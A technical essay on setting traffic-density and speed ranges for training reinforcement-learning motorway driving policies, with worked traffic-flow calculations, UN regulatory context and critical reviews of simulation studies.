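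Companies can also extend an ODD to faster roads in stages. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, announced in January 2024 that it would begin driverless freeway trips around Phoenix with its own employees as passengers. In November 2025, it announced freeway trips for the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its taxis had by then carried the public on city streets for years, but Waymo evidently did not consider this experience at lower speeds enough to open freeways to everyone at once.

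### The new UN rules

In June 2026, WP.29 adopted broader rules, which cover systems that perform the entire driving task. It voted twice because vehicle rules come under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept vehicles approved by other members without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, has no such mutual recognition.

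The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The formal notice (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation would count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected it to enter into force in about a month. The version for the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only in countries that adopt it into their own law.

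Neither agreement gives designers a range of densities to train on. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft global regulation, manufacturers must describe the ODD, including speed limits, other road users and the traffic context. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Instead, manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also show that their simulations are credible and that they understand the simulations' limitations. A training range chosen without a reason would weaken the safety case.

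Rules specific to learned driving are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Japan proposed a process for considering requirements for systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The first step in that process is to identify the issues.

### Measuring the traffic

Many motorways have detectors that count passing vehicles and measure their speeds. They can supply months of data for the exact road in the ODD, at all hours and in all weather. Density can then be calculated from $k=q/v$, but only if $v$ is the space-mean speed.

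Suppose 1,600 vehicles per hour pass in one lane, half at 20 km/h and half at 80 km/h. The plain average of the measured speeds is 50 km/h, which suggests 32 vehicles per kilometre. But the slow vehicles contribute 800/20 = 40 vehicles per kilometre and the fast ones 800/80 = 10, so the true density is 50. The plain average is too high because slow vehicles spend longer on each kilometre of road than fast ones, while the detector counts each vehicle once. In general, the correct average for $n$ vehicles is the harmonic mean,

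$$v=\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/v_i},$$

which is 32 km/h here. The error is largest in stop-and-go traffic, so a designer who uses the plain average will set the upper density limit too low.

Long averaging periods have a similar effect. If the density is 100 vehicles per kilometre for one minute and 25 for the next four, the five-minute average is 40, but the vehicle still has to drive through the minute of higher density. One-minute records, or counts of individual vehicles, are therefore better for setting limits.

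Detectors don't record how drivers close gaps or change lanes between measuring points. Researchers study this with recorded trajectories, such as those in highD, a public dataset from 2018 of drone recordings of German motorways. It covers about 110,000 vehicles at six sites near Cologne, on stretches of about 420 m. These recordings are a good source for the distances drivers keep, the spread of their speeds and how often they change lanes. A designer can use them, for example, to set limits for the time gap in a driver model.

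The highD recordings are much less useful for setting density limits. The dataset contains 16.5 hours of traffic, and its sites have four or six lanes in total, so the average flow is between 1,100 and 1,700 vehicles per lane per hour. This fits busy traffic that is mostly still moving well. HighD includes some congestion, but a range based on its most common densities would exclude most of the densities found in a jam. Drones also need good weather and daylight, so the recordings can't show how people drive at night or in heavy rain. Some sites have no speed limit, so their highest speeds are a poor guide for a road with a limit of 110 km/h.

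The stretch is also short, and a car at 110 km/h crosses its 420 m in 14 seconds. That is long enough to measure the car's distance from the one ahead, but too short to observe the same driver in free flow, at the end of a queue and in stop-and-go traffic.

Short recordings are also likely to miss rare events. If a traffic condition arises at random once every 100 hours on average, 16.5 hours of recordings have about an 85% chance of containing no example of it. The highest density in a short dataset is therefore likely to be lower than the highest on the road.

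Larger studies of everyday driving can fill part of this gap. A European Commission analysis listed by GlobalAutoRegs used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars, to test which measurements separate crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a random crash looked more dangerous by this measure than a random piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. A designer with too few recordings of dense traffic could therefore start by checking whether training includes the short distances found before crashes, although crash records don't show how often those distances occur on the road in question.

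### Setting the limits for one motorway

The motorway with a free-flow speed of 110 km/h, a capacity of 2,200 vehicles per hour per lane and a jam density of 140 vehicles per kilometre can serve as an example. Its critical density is

$$k_c=\frac{2200}{110}=20\ \text{vehicles per km}.$$

Above that, the flow falls in a straight line to zero at 140, so the slope is $w=2200/(140-20)=18.3$ km/h and the average speed is

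$$v(k)=w\,\frac{k_j-k}{k}.$$

At 50 vehicles per kilometre this gives $18.3\times 90/50=33$ km/h. The gaps in the table assume vehicles 5 m long.

| Vehicles per km | Average speed | Flow per hour | Average gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 km/h | 1,100 | 95 m | 3.1 s |
| 20 | 110 km/h | 2,200 | 45 m | 1.5 s |
| 30 | 67 km/h | 2,017 | 28 m | 1.5 s |
| 50 | 33 km/h | 1,650 | 15 m | 1.6 s |
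| 100 | 7 km/h | 733 | 5 m | 2.5 s |

Suppose a year of one-minute records from this road shows densities up to 85 vehicles per kilometre. The designer could choose a training range from 0 to 100. The range can start at 0 because the road is sometimes empty at night and an empty road is easy to simulate. The margin of 15 above the recorded maximum allows for peaks shorter than a minute and for traffic that gets heavier over the years. Extending the range to the jam density of 140 would add little, because no vehicles move at that density and the policy could only wait.

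The same margin has very different effects at different densities. Between 85 and 100 vehicles per kilometre, the average speed falls from 12 to 7 km/h. Between 20 and 25, it falls from 110 to 84 km/h. If the upper limit for a policy meant only for free-flowing traffic were 20, a measurement error of a few vehicles per kilometre would put the policy in noticeably slower traffic than any it was trained on. A limit well away from the critical density, on either side, is safer.

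The speed range needs a margin as well, because 110 km/h is only an average. If lorries on this road drive at 80 km/h and the fastest cars at 130, the simulated drivers' desired speeds should cover that interval, even if the ego vehicle never exceeds 110. Otherwise, the policy would never practise changing lane in front of a car approaching from behind 20 km/h faster than the ego vehicle.

Covering every density still leaves out some situations if each episode has the same density everywhere. Suppose traffic at 15 vehicles per kilometre and 110 km/h reaches a queue with 90 vehicles per kilometre. The flow is 1,650 vehicles per hour before the queue and 917 inside it. The end of the queue therefore moves towards the arriving traffic at

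$$\frac{1650-917}{90-15}\approx 10\ \text{km/h}.$$

Drivers approach the end of this queue at 110 km/h and have to slow to 10 km/h. The traffic densities before and inside the queue are both within the training range, but a policy trained at only one density per episode gets no practice at this braking. The designer needs to include some episodes in which the density changes along the road.

### Drawing density and speed together

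Drawing density and average speed independently is the simplest way to use the two ranges, but it can produce flows far above the road's capacity. On this motorway, density ranges from 0 to 100 vehicles per kilometre and speed from 7 to 110 km/h, so one draw might combine 50 vehicles per kilometre with 110 km/h. The flow would be 5,500 vehicles per hour, two and a half times the capacity, and each vehicle would cover the 15 m gap to the one ahead in half a second.

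If density and speed are both drawn uniformly, about 60% of the combinations are faster than the diagram allows at their density, and about half of all combinations exceed the road's capacity. A policy trained this way would spend most of its episodes in traffic that doesn't occur on this road. Since training maximises the average return, the policy could improve in that traffic while getting worse on the real road.

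With joint sampling, the designer draws a density $k$ first and then a speed that fits it:

$$p(k,v)=p(k)\,p(v\mid k).$$

The simplest choice for $p(v\mid k)$ is the speed from the diagram plus random variation, for example 27 to 39 km/h at 50 vehicles per kilometre. Sampling recorded pairs of density and speed is better when there are enough of them, because real traffic doesn't follow a single curve. At 25 vehicles per kilometre the diagram gives 84 km/h, but if flow drops by a fifth after traffic breaks down, the speed at the same density would be about 67 km/h. Recorded pairs include both states, while a curve through their average might give a speed between them that is rare on the road.

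However, pairs recorded on clear days leave out the sparse, slow traffic of a foggy road, which independent sampling would include. Such combinations lie below the curve and are possible because drivers can always go more slowly than the density requires. Only combinations above the curve should be considered for removal. The designer should add slow, sparse traffic, for instance by lowering the speed limit in some episodes.

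It also matters which speed the designer draws. Combining 50 vehicles per kilometre with a speed limit of 110 km/h causes no problem, because simulated drivers who follow the Intelligent Driver Model will slow down to about 33 km/h by themselves. The trouble begins when the simulator also starts every vehicle at 110 km/h. With the time gap of 1.4 s that this diagram implies, the desired gap at that speed is 45 m, three times the actual gap of 15 m. The model's acceleration is then

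$$a\,(1-1-3^2)=-9a.$$

If the maximum acceleration $a$ is 1 m/s², every driver brakes at 9 m/s² in the first step, which is harder than many cars can brake. The episode then begins with an emergency unrelated to dense traffic. The designer can avoid this by starting vehicles at a speed that fits the density, or by letting the traffic settle before the ego vehicle enters.

Averages over several lanes can also hide combinations of density and speed. Suppose a queue for an exit fills the right lane with 80 vehicles per kilometre at 14 km/h, while the left lane has 15 per kilometre at 110 km/h. The average is about 48 vehicles per kilometre of lane at 29 km/h, which looks like ordinary congestion. But a policy driving in the left lane may be moving almost 100 km/h faster than the queued cars, any of which might pull out. A designer should therefore sample each lane's density and speed where the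 data allow it, and preserve the differences between neighbouring lanes.

### Implausible traffic as a stress test

Removing every combination above the curve would go too far, because the curve describes the average over a stretch of road. Individual drivers do follow half a second behind the car ahead, even though an entire lane can't do so for long. Training should include groups of two or three cars close together at high speed, which the designer can add to otherwise normal traffic.

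The curve also depends on how the vehicles are driven. If most vehicles on this motorway were automated and kept time gaps of 0.5 s, the critical density would rise from 20 to 45 vehicles per kilometre, and the capacity would be about 4,900 vehicles per hour. Dense traffic at 110 km/h would then be normal, although it is impossible with today's drivers on this road. The policy does not have to be trained for such traffic now, but testing it in these conditions can show early whether it would need retraining.

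Sensor faults are another reason to test outside the plausible region. If a radar reports a stationary queue as moving at 110 km/h, the policy receives an observation that no real traffic would produce, and it still has to choose an action. Slowing down might be the best response, but a developer can only check whether the policy does this by testing it on such inputs.

The results need careful interpretation, because the policy may have no way to avoid a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle is in a line of cars travelling at 110 km/h with 15 m gaps, and the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s². If the ego vehicle reacts within 0.3 s and brakes equally hard, it loses 9 m of the gap and avoids hitting the car ahead. But a human driver behind who takes a second to react travels 31 m before braking, and hits the ego vehicle if there is nowhere to swerve. A collision in this test is therefore weak evidence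 about the quality of the policy. If the test gave the policy time to create more space beforehand, it is more useful to measure whether it tried to do so.

Developers should also report these tests separately. A reader couldn't tell from a combined success rate whether the policy is slightly unreliable in ordinary traffic or fails mostly in traffic it may never encounter.

### Recording the reasons

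For the example motorway, the record could look like this:

| What the designer sets | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Density in each lane | 0 to 100 per km | Highest one-minute value is 85; margin for short peaks and growth |
| Starting speed of traffic | Drawn to fit the density | Independent draws are mostly impossible on this road |
| Desired speeds of other drivers | 80 to 130 km/h | Lorries and the fastest cars in the detector data |
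| Speed limit | 50 to 110 km/h | Roadworks and fog, which recordings from clear days leave out |
| Density along the road | Constant in some episodes, changing in others | Vehicles meet the ends of queues |
| Whole lanes with half-second gaps | Separate tests only | Above capacity with current drivers |

The record should also name the road, the dates and the averaging period of the data, because the same range limit means something different in one-minute records than in hourly averages. The designer can then use the record to see what to update when the road changes. If the road authority raises the speed limit to 130 km/h, the ranges for the speed limit and the drivers' desired speeds need new data. The densities need checking too, because with the same drivers the critical density would fall from 20 to about 17 vehicles per kilometre.

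## Deciding how wide the range should be and where it should lie

The records for the example motorway justify training at any density from 0 to 100 vehicles per kilometre, but the designer still has to decide how to distribute the training episodes within those limits. The designer could give every episode the same typical density, draw densities evenly from the whole range, concentrate on the dense end, or vary several other traffic properties as well. Researchers have tried all four approaches, though mostly in experiments that changed more than one thing at once.

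### One density or many

In 2020, Li and colleagues compared the first two approaches in PGDrive. They trained two policies on the same 100 maps. One always drove at a density setting of 0.1, which put about 10 other vehicles on a map. For the other, the simulator drew the setting uniformly between 0 and 0.4, so the policy met from 0 to about 40 vehicles. Li and colleagues then tested both policies on unseen maps at seven settings from 0 to 0.6, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

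The success rates were published as a graph, with the pattern described in words. In dense traffic, the fixed-density policy "fails completely", while the varied-density policy keeps a relatively high success rate. The varied-density policy also did better at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which were not used to train either policy. Unfamiliar maps probably didn't cause the failures, because in a separate experiment, policies trained on more than 40 maps succeeded as often on unseen maps as on their training maps.

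However, a density setting of 0.6 is further from the fixed-density policy's training traffic than from the other policy's. It is six times the only value the fixed-density policy trained on, and one and a half times the other policy's training maximum. The average gap is about 12 m at 0.6, 20 m at 0.4 and 95 m at 0.1.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because drawing densities from 0 to 0.4 made the traffic more varied and doubled the average density from 0.1 to 0.2. As a simplified example, the triangular diagram with Wu and colleagues' driver settings gives a speed of 30 m/s at 10 vehicles per kilometre and 18 m/s at 40. Suppose these are the best speeds for the ego vehicle, and that the return falls with the square of any deviation from them. A policy that trains equally at both densities but can't distinguish them will drive at 24 m/s. At 40 vehicles per kilometre that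 is 6 m/s too fast, whereas a policy trained only at 10 is 12 m/s too fast. But a policy trained only at 32 vehicles per kilometre would also drive at 24 m/s, because that is the speed the diagram gives for that density. If a policy can't observe the density, training on a range only moves its behaviour towards an average.

Variety in traffic density itself helps when the policy can observe how dense the traffic is. The policy can then learn to drive at 30 m/s with gaps of 95 m and at 18 m/s with gaps of 20 m, which gives it some basis for slowing further when the gaps shrink to 12 m. A policy trained at one density gets much less practice at adjusting its speed to the gap. PGDrive's policies receive 240 distance readings from all around the vehicle, so they can observe how crowded the road is, and variety plausibly contributed to the result. Training two more policies, at constant densities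 of 0.2 and 0.4, would show how much it contributed.

In recent density tests, Huang and colleagues (2026) and Ahmad and colleagues (2025) trained each policy at a single traffic level and measured what happened when the traffic changed. Their results therefore don't show whether a wider training range would have helped either.

### Variety on a ring road

Wu and colleagues trained a policy to smooth stop-and-go waves on ring roads of 220 to 270 m, then tested it on ring roads of 210 to 290 m. This widened the density range from 81–100 vehicles per kilometre in training to 76–105 in testing. At the test densities, perfectly even traffic moves at 2.5 to 6.2 m/s.

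In each episode, the automated vehicle first drove like a human for 75 seconds so that waves could form. Wu and colleagues then measured the average speed of all vehicles over the last 100 seconds, and averaged the results of ten runs at each density. These speeds stayed close to the upper reference curve, which shows the speed of perfectly even traffic, throughout the training range and slightly beyond it on both sides.

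The network's small size may be part of the reason. One of the two versions had three inputs (the vehicle's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead) and two layers of three units. It had only 28 adjustable numbers for computing the acceleration, so it had little capacity to learn a separate response to each track length. The units' outputs also level off for large inputs, so a slightly longer gap can't produce an extreme acceleration.

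Wu and colleagues compared the learned policies with two hand-designed controllers tuned for one traffic condition. Both removed the waves only at or below the density they were tuned for. One, FollowerStopper, aims for a speed that the designer sets in advance, here 4.15 m/s. Evenly flowing traffic on a 230 m ring moves at only about 3.45 m/s, so a vehicle aiming for 4.15 m/s will keep catching up with the car ahead.

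This is a good illustration of how tuning for one condition can fail, but it doesn't measure the value of a wide training range, because the hand-designed controllers differ from the learned policies in many other ways. Measuring that value would have required a comparison with the same small network trained only on a 260 m ring. If that policy also performed well from 210 to 290 m, the variety of tracks would have been unnecessary.

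Another result from Wu and colleagues suggests that some kinds of variety may be unnecessary in training. Policies trained among simulated drivers who accelerated without random errors still smoothed the traffic when they added those errors in the tests. However, the training had included different densities, so it had already exposed the policies to many patterns of speed and gap.

### Training at the highest inflow

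Designers who can't train a policy on every traffic condition might choose the most difficult traffic, hoping the policy will also cope with easier conditions. Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with their 30 policies for a single-lane motorway merge, each trained on a different combination of main-road inflow, share of automated vehicles and placement of those vehicles. They ran each evaluation with the same 100 random seeds and measured average speed and the number of vehicles leaving the road per hour.

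Policies trained at the highest inflow, 2,000 vehicles per hour, performed best across test inflows from 1,600 to 2,000. A policy trained at 1,650 performed noticeably worse as the inflow rose. Zhang and colleagues selected the policy trained at 2,000 with 30% automated vehicles in random positions. Traffic was significantly better with this policy than with only human drivers, even when just 1% of vehicles were automated.

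Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that the explanation is the variety of heavy traffic rather than its difficulty. At a high inflow, queues form and dissolve, so the policy encounters both dense and sparse stretches, whereas at a low inflow the traffic is mostly sparse. Training at a constant inflow of 2,000 may therefore have produced a wider range of densities than training at a constant 1,650. Comparing the densities around the automated vehicles during training at each inflow would test this hypothesis.

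Two of their other results fit the same explanation. Policies trained with automated vehicles in random positions did better than those trained with evenly spaced ones, even when the tests used even spacing. Training also worked best when 30% of vehicles were automated, although 10% is arguably harder because fewer vehicles can smooth the traffic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a medium share lets each policy experience automated vehicles both close together and far apart. If they are right, designers should look for settings that produce varied traffic, which the hardest setting will only sometimes do.

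The tests favoured the policies trained at 2,000, though, because the inflow never exceeded that value, whereas the policies trained at 1,650 faced inflows up to 21% above theirs. The experiment shows that a policy trained in heavy traffic can also work in somewhat lighter traffic, but it didn't test the policies trained at 2,000 in heavier traffic than they were trained in.

Raising the test inflow to 2,200 might not fill this gap. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the outflow rose with the inflow, fell as congestion developed, and then levelled off. Beyond that point, additional vehicles mostly lengthen the queue. Sending more cars from the side road, or using drivers who keep longer gaps, would be a better way to create harder traffic at the merge.

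Zhang and colleagues also chose the best policy using the same test conditions they used to report its performance. If 30 policies were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the average. They ran each test with 100 seeds, which makes chance differences between tests small but doesn't remove differences between training runs, and they trained only one policy per combination.

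Their later tests reduce this concern, because those tests played no part in the selection. On a road joined by two side roads, the chosen policy improved on human traffic even when the junctions were only 200 m apart, and the improvement was larger when they were farther apart. On a two-lane road with automated vehicles only in the right lane, it increased the outflow by about 4% and roughly doubled the average speed. The roads in these tests were new to the policy, but the main-road inflow per lane was still at most 2,000.

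### Eight or nine vehicles per lane

Zwetsloot tried the same idea for a single car on a motorway, training policies with either DQN (deep Q-network) or QR-DQN, which also estimates how widely the return could vary. Each method trained policies in three kinds of traffic: 7 vehicles per lane (the default), 6 to 9 per lane, and 8 or 9 per lane.

Zwetsloot trained five policies for each combination and tested every policy in ten runs, with 5 to 10 vehicles per lane. The runs lasted up to 100 steps, much longer than the training episodes, to make crashes more likely. The table gives the average number of crashes in ten runs, with its standard error.

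| Vehicles per lane in training | DQN, crashes | QR-DQN, crashes | QR-DQN, reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 ± 1.69 | 3.8 ± 1.07 | 0.754 |
| 6 to 9 | 3.4 ± 1.44 | 3.4 ± 1.03 | 0.766 |
| 8 or 9 | 3.0 ± 0.71 | 1.6 ± 0.68 | 0.746 |

Policies trained on 8 or 9 vehicles crashed least with both methods. For QR-DQN, widening the range from 7 to 6–9 made little difference, but moving it to the dense end more than halved the crashes and reduced the reward per step by only about 1% compared with the default.

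The evidence is weak, however. The difference between 3.8 and 1.6 crashes is 2.2, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{1.07^2+0.68^2}\approx 1.27,$$

so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors. With five policies in each group, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. If the true difference is 2.2, a repetition would need about 13 policies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level.

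Most of the tests also had traffic no denser than in training. For a policy trained on 8 or 9 vehicles, three of the six possible test values (5, 6 and 7) are lighter than the training traffic and only one (10) is denser, so on average each policy met denser traffic in fewer than two of its ten runs. Zwetsloot doesn't report crashes separately for each value, so the low crash average could come entirely from the lighter traffic.

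In Zwetsloot's figures, the QR-DQN policies trained on 7 vehicles crashed 2.8 times in ten runs at that density and 3.8 times in the varied tests, although he concludes that all the policies did better in the varied tests. The two groups trained on several densities crashed as often in the varied tests as in their own training traffic. This is what one would expect if training on varied traffic made the policies more robust, but the differences could again be due to chance.

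### When difficult traffic includes the easy kind

Training at the difficult end of the range works best when a solution for the hard condition also solves the easy one. For example, Li and colleagues found that a policy trained with a friction coefficient of 0.6 between the wheels and the road coped better with different road surfaces than one trained with 1.0.

A car that brakes as hard as the surface allows needs about 34 m to stop from 20 m/s when the friction coefficient is 0.6, and 20 m when it is 1.0. A policy that brakes early enough for the slippery road will therefore also stop in time on the road with more grip, though the trip may take longer. A policy trained on the road with more grip may brake too late on the slippery one.

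Density is different because sparse traffic is usually faster. At 100 vehicles per kilometre, traffic on the example motorway moves at 7 km/h. A policy trained only in that traffic would get plenty of practice with short gaps but none at 110 km/h. When the road cleared, it would have to brake and steer at speeds outside its training, so traffic that seems easier could be more dangerous. Zwetsloot's experiment hardly tests this, because the roads it compares differ by only a few vehicles per lane.

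The merge study avoids the problem in another way, because traffic at an inflow of 2,000 includes free-flowing stretches as well as queues. A designer who wants to concentrate on dense traffic can do the same by letting queues form and clear within an episode, or can keep some sparse, fast episodes in the training.

### Varying many things at once

Zwetsloot also trained policies with four properties randomised together: the number of vehicles, the number of lanes, how closely the vehicles cluster around the ego vehicle, and how willing other drivers are to move out of the way. The tests used wider ranges of all four. QR-DQN policies trained this way crashed 2.2 times in ten runs on average, compared with 2.4 for those trained on the default road. DQN policies crashed 3.8 times, compared with 3.4. Both differences are far smaller than their standard errors.

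This is also a second test of training in difficult conditions, which brought no clear benefit here. The training range was 7 to 9 vehicles per lane, at or above the default. The roads had 2 or 3 lanes, which Zwetsloot considers harder than wider roads, and vehicles clustered at least as closely as by default. Only the other drivers' politeness made driving easier than the default. This result is a reason to be cautious about the low crash count from training with 8 or 9 vehicles per lane.

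The tests were probably too easy to show much difference. They included roads with up to 6 lanes and more polite drivers, and policies trained on the default road crashed less often in these tests than on the default road. When a policy rarely needs what it learned from difficult training, a real improvement is hard to measure with 50 runs.

Randomising many properties also makes any particular combination rare. Suppose a crash is likely only when four independent properties are all in the hardest tenth of their ranges. That combination occurs in one episode out of 10,000. Zwetsloot's training lasted about 100,000 steps, or a few thousand full episodes, so it would probably never occur during training. If only one property mattered, one episode in ten would provide relevant practice.

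Training on each difficulty separately does not reliably prepare a policy to handle them together. Li and colleagues trained one policy on 100 maps with three road sections each, such as a curve followed by a roundabout and a ramp. They trained another on 300 maps with a single section each. Both policies learned their own tasks, but the one trained on single sections did worse on new maps with three. Both training sets contained 300 sections, so the difference lay in how the sections were combined. The same could happen if a designer trained a policy on dense traffic and on slow drivers but never on both together.

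Two studies of driving at the limits of tyre grip suggest that designers should be selective about which properties they vary in training. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* tested policies in 100 simulated trials each. Keeping the starting state constant during training lowered the success rate from 75% to 46%, while keeping the tyre properties constant lowered it only to 73%, so most of the measured benefit came from varying the starting state. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, policies trained with every vehicle parameter randomised were slower than those trained with only friction randomised, and scored worse on a measure of driving off the track. Neither study varied the traffic, so the results can't show which traffic properties a designer should vary.

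### Cautious driving

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states, "Broader is not always better." A policy trained on a wide range of conditions may prefer actions that are safe in all of them, and so be needlessly careful in ordinary ones.

Widening the training range adds worse conditions, and the policy loses more speed in the other conditions because it averages across all of them. The same averaging makes a policy refuse safe gaps when it can't recognise slow drivers.

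In driving experiments, training in more varied traffic has sometimes reduced performance only slightly. At the training inflow, Lin and colleagues' policy trained in randomised traffic drove about 3% slower than the one trained in plain traffic. The drawback was clearer for Kreidieh and colleagues' policies, which left needlessly large gaps after training with too many lane changes.

However, slow driving isn't always a sign of caution. In the racing study, the policies trained on the widest variation were both slower and worse at staying on the track. The paper suggests that they drove more conservatively, but that would normally make them leave the track less often. They may have learned the task less well.

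A designer can tell why a policy drives more slowly in ordinary traffic by checking how often it fails there. If it fails less often, it is probably cautious, and giving it better information about the traffic may restore some speed. If it fails more often, it probably needs more training or a larger network.

### Interference between conditions

A network uses many of the same weights in every kind of traffic, so learning in one condition can undo learning in another. Training methods that follow the gradient of the average return add up the changes that each condition calls for:

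$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\big[\nabla R(\pi,c)\big].$$

Suppose that increasing one weight makes the car follow more closely. In light traffic, this raises the return by 3 points per unit because the car loses less time. In dense traffic, it lowers the return by the same amount because the car can't stop in time when a queue forms. If both kinds of traffic are equally common, the two effects cancel and training leaves the weight unchanged. Training in only one kind of traffic would change it.

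The network can overcome this interference by learning to treat the conditions differently, for example with some units that respond only to short gaps. That requires observations that distinguish the conditions, enough units, and enough training for the units to specialise. Interference is therefore partly temporary, and more computing can reduce it.

A wide range also makes it harder to judge whether an action was good. Suppose a policy's return averages 90 in light traffic and 30 in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. If it trains only in light traffic, the variance of the return is 100. If it trains equally in both, the variance is

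$$10^2+30^2=1000,$$

because each average is 30 points from the overall average of 60. Estimating the average return with the same precision then takes ten times as many episodes. Most of this variation comes from the traffic and not from the policy's actions. Many training methods reduce the problem by comparing each return with the return they expected in that situation, but this only works if the expectation takes the traffic into account.

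### Episodes that no policy can complete

A very wide range may include traffic that is impossible to drive through. Zwetsloot points out that episodes with such traffic waste training time and can make it harder for the policy to find consistent patterns.

Episodes with impossibly dense traffic can also reward bad habits. Li and colleagues' reward function deducts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 5 for leaving the road, so a policy that is bound to hit another car loses fewer points if it steers off the road first. A few such episodes will hardly affect the average, but if they make up a fifth of the training, the policy has an incentive to leave the road whenever it is surrounded, even in traffic that a better policy could handle.

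Combinations that can't occur on any road have a similar effect. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible or inconsistent parameters can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. For instance, if a simulator often combines 15 m gaps with a speed of 110 km/h, short gaps no longer indicate slow traffic, and the policy can't use them as an early sign of a queue.

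A simple check is to plot the success rate against density during training. If the rate stays at zero above some density but rises below it, running a hand-written rule on the denser episodes can help show whether they are solvable, as with the one-lane road. If they are, the policy needs more help with dense traffic.

### Longer training

A wider range spreads the same amount of practice over more conditions. If Zwetsloot's policies trained for 4,000 episodes, those trained with 6 to 9 vehicles per lane would have had about 1,000 episodes at each value, while those trained with 8 or 9 would have had 2,000. The policies from the narrower range may have done well partly because they had twice as much practice in dense traffic. Training on the wider range for twice as many steps would show whether this was the reason.

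Two studies of vibration control in car powertrains describe the same drawback. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025) states that a nearly optimal policy may still be attainable with an enormous number of episodes and a large network. Its method reduces the need for both by combining the learned policy with a conventional controller, which provides the basic response, so the policy only has to correct for errors in the controller's model.

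Driving policies could divide the work in the same way, with a car-following formula as the conventional controller. The policy would then start with a reasonable response to every gap and speed in the range, instead of having to learn each one from collisions. Its corrections could still be wrong in unfamiliar traffic, so the designer would need to limit their size.

Some drawbacks of a given width shrink with more training and others don't, so two widths should be compared at more than one training length. After a short training run, a narrow range can look better only because the policy finishes learning it sooner. If the wide-range policy is still improving when training stops, the experiment measures how fast it learns but gives little evidence of how well it will eventually drive.

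### An intermediate width

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three range widths, although for a walking robot. The policies' typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s for the narrow range, 0.20 m/s for the middle range and 0.27 m/s for the wide one. Sideways and turning movements hardly changed.

This result fits the idea that a range can be too narrow or too wide. The middle range unsurprisingly came out best, because the researchers had tuned it to balance robustness against accuracy. The wide range's advantage over the narrow one is more informative, because they had tuned neither. If the same were true of driving, a designer who was unsure about the width would do better to choose a range that was slightly too wide than one that was slightly too narrow. But a robot's joints and a motorway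 differ in so many ways that this is only a reason to test several widths.

### How precisely the range has to match the road

A designer rarely knows exactly what traffic in a new area is like. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters if the designer's estimate is wrong. They took a policy that had learned from human drivers in Boston and trained it further on maps of Singapore, in a simulator where copies of the policy drive the other vehicles. This raised its success rate in recorded Singapore scenes from 42% to over 90%.

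Wang and colleagues drew the traffic density for each simulated scene from a distribution fitted to Singapore traffic, then deliberately introduced errors into that distribution. Moderate errors hardly affected the results, but large errors clearly reduced the success rate. Wang and colleagues explain that the density only determines where vehicles start and where they are going, so a moderate error doesn't greatly change the interactions the policy practises. With a large error, the traffic is consistently too sparse or too dense for the practice to be useful.

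This is encouraging for designers who have only rough traffic counts, but the roads in the study were nearly empty by motorway standards. The typical training scene had 4 vehicles on about 10 km of lanes, or 0.36 per kilometre. Halving that density would remove only two vehicles, whereas halving a density of 30 vehicles per kilometre on the example motorway turns congestion into free flow and raises the average speed from 67 to 110 km/h.

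The average density was also a poor description of the traffic. The simulated and recorded scenes had similar densities, but the typical distance from a vehicle to its nearest neighbour was 124 m in the simulation and 27 m in the recordings. In a separate check, a program could distinguish simulated scenes from recorded ones almost perfectly. The policy still did well, but it had also been trained on human driving in Boston, which may have prepared it for closer traffic. The result therefore doesn't show that spacing is unimportant for a policy trained from scratch.

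Wang and colleagues used one density distribution for the whole city, but set speeds separately for each piece of road, with an average of 85% of the local limit. They reasoned that vehicle lengths and safe gaps restrict how much density can vary within a city, whereas speed limits differ widely between streets and highways. On a single motorway, however, the speed limit is usually the same for long stretches, while density can go from almost zero to jam levels within an hour.

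### Choosing a distribution for the example motorway

The evidence gives no reason to train at only one density when the road has many. It also doesn't justify leaving out light traffic, even though the dense end deserves extra practice. A designer can allow for both by mixing two distributions:

$$p(k)=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{road}}(k)+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{dense}}(k).$$

Here $p_{\text{road}}$ is the distribution of densities in the road's records, $p_{\text{dense}}$ is a distribution that covers only heavy traffic, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of episodes the designer reserves for $p_{\text{dense}}$.

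Suppose densities above 50 vehicles per kilometre make up 2% of the records. If the simulator used the records alone, the policy would meet such traffic in one episode out of 50. If it drew evenly from 0 to 100, half of all episodes would be that dense, and the policy might become too cautious for ordinary driving. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 and a dense part that runs evenly from 50 to 100, the share is

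$$0.8\times 0.02+0.2=21.6\%.$$

The policy gets about eleven times as much training in heavy traffic as it would from the records alone, and four fifths of the episodes still reflect real road conditions.

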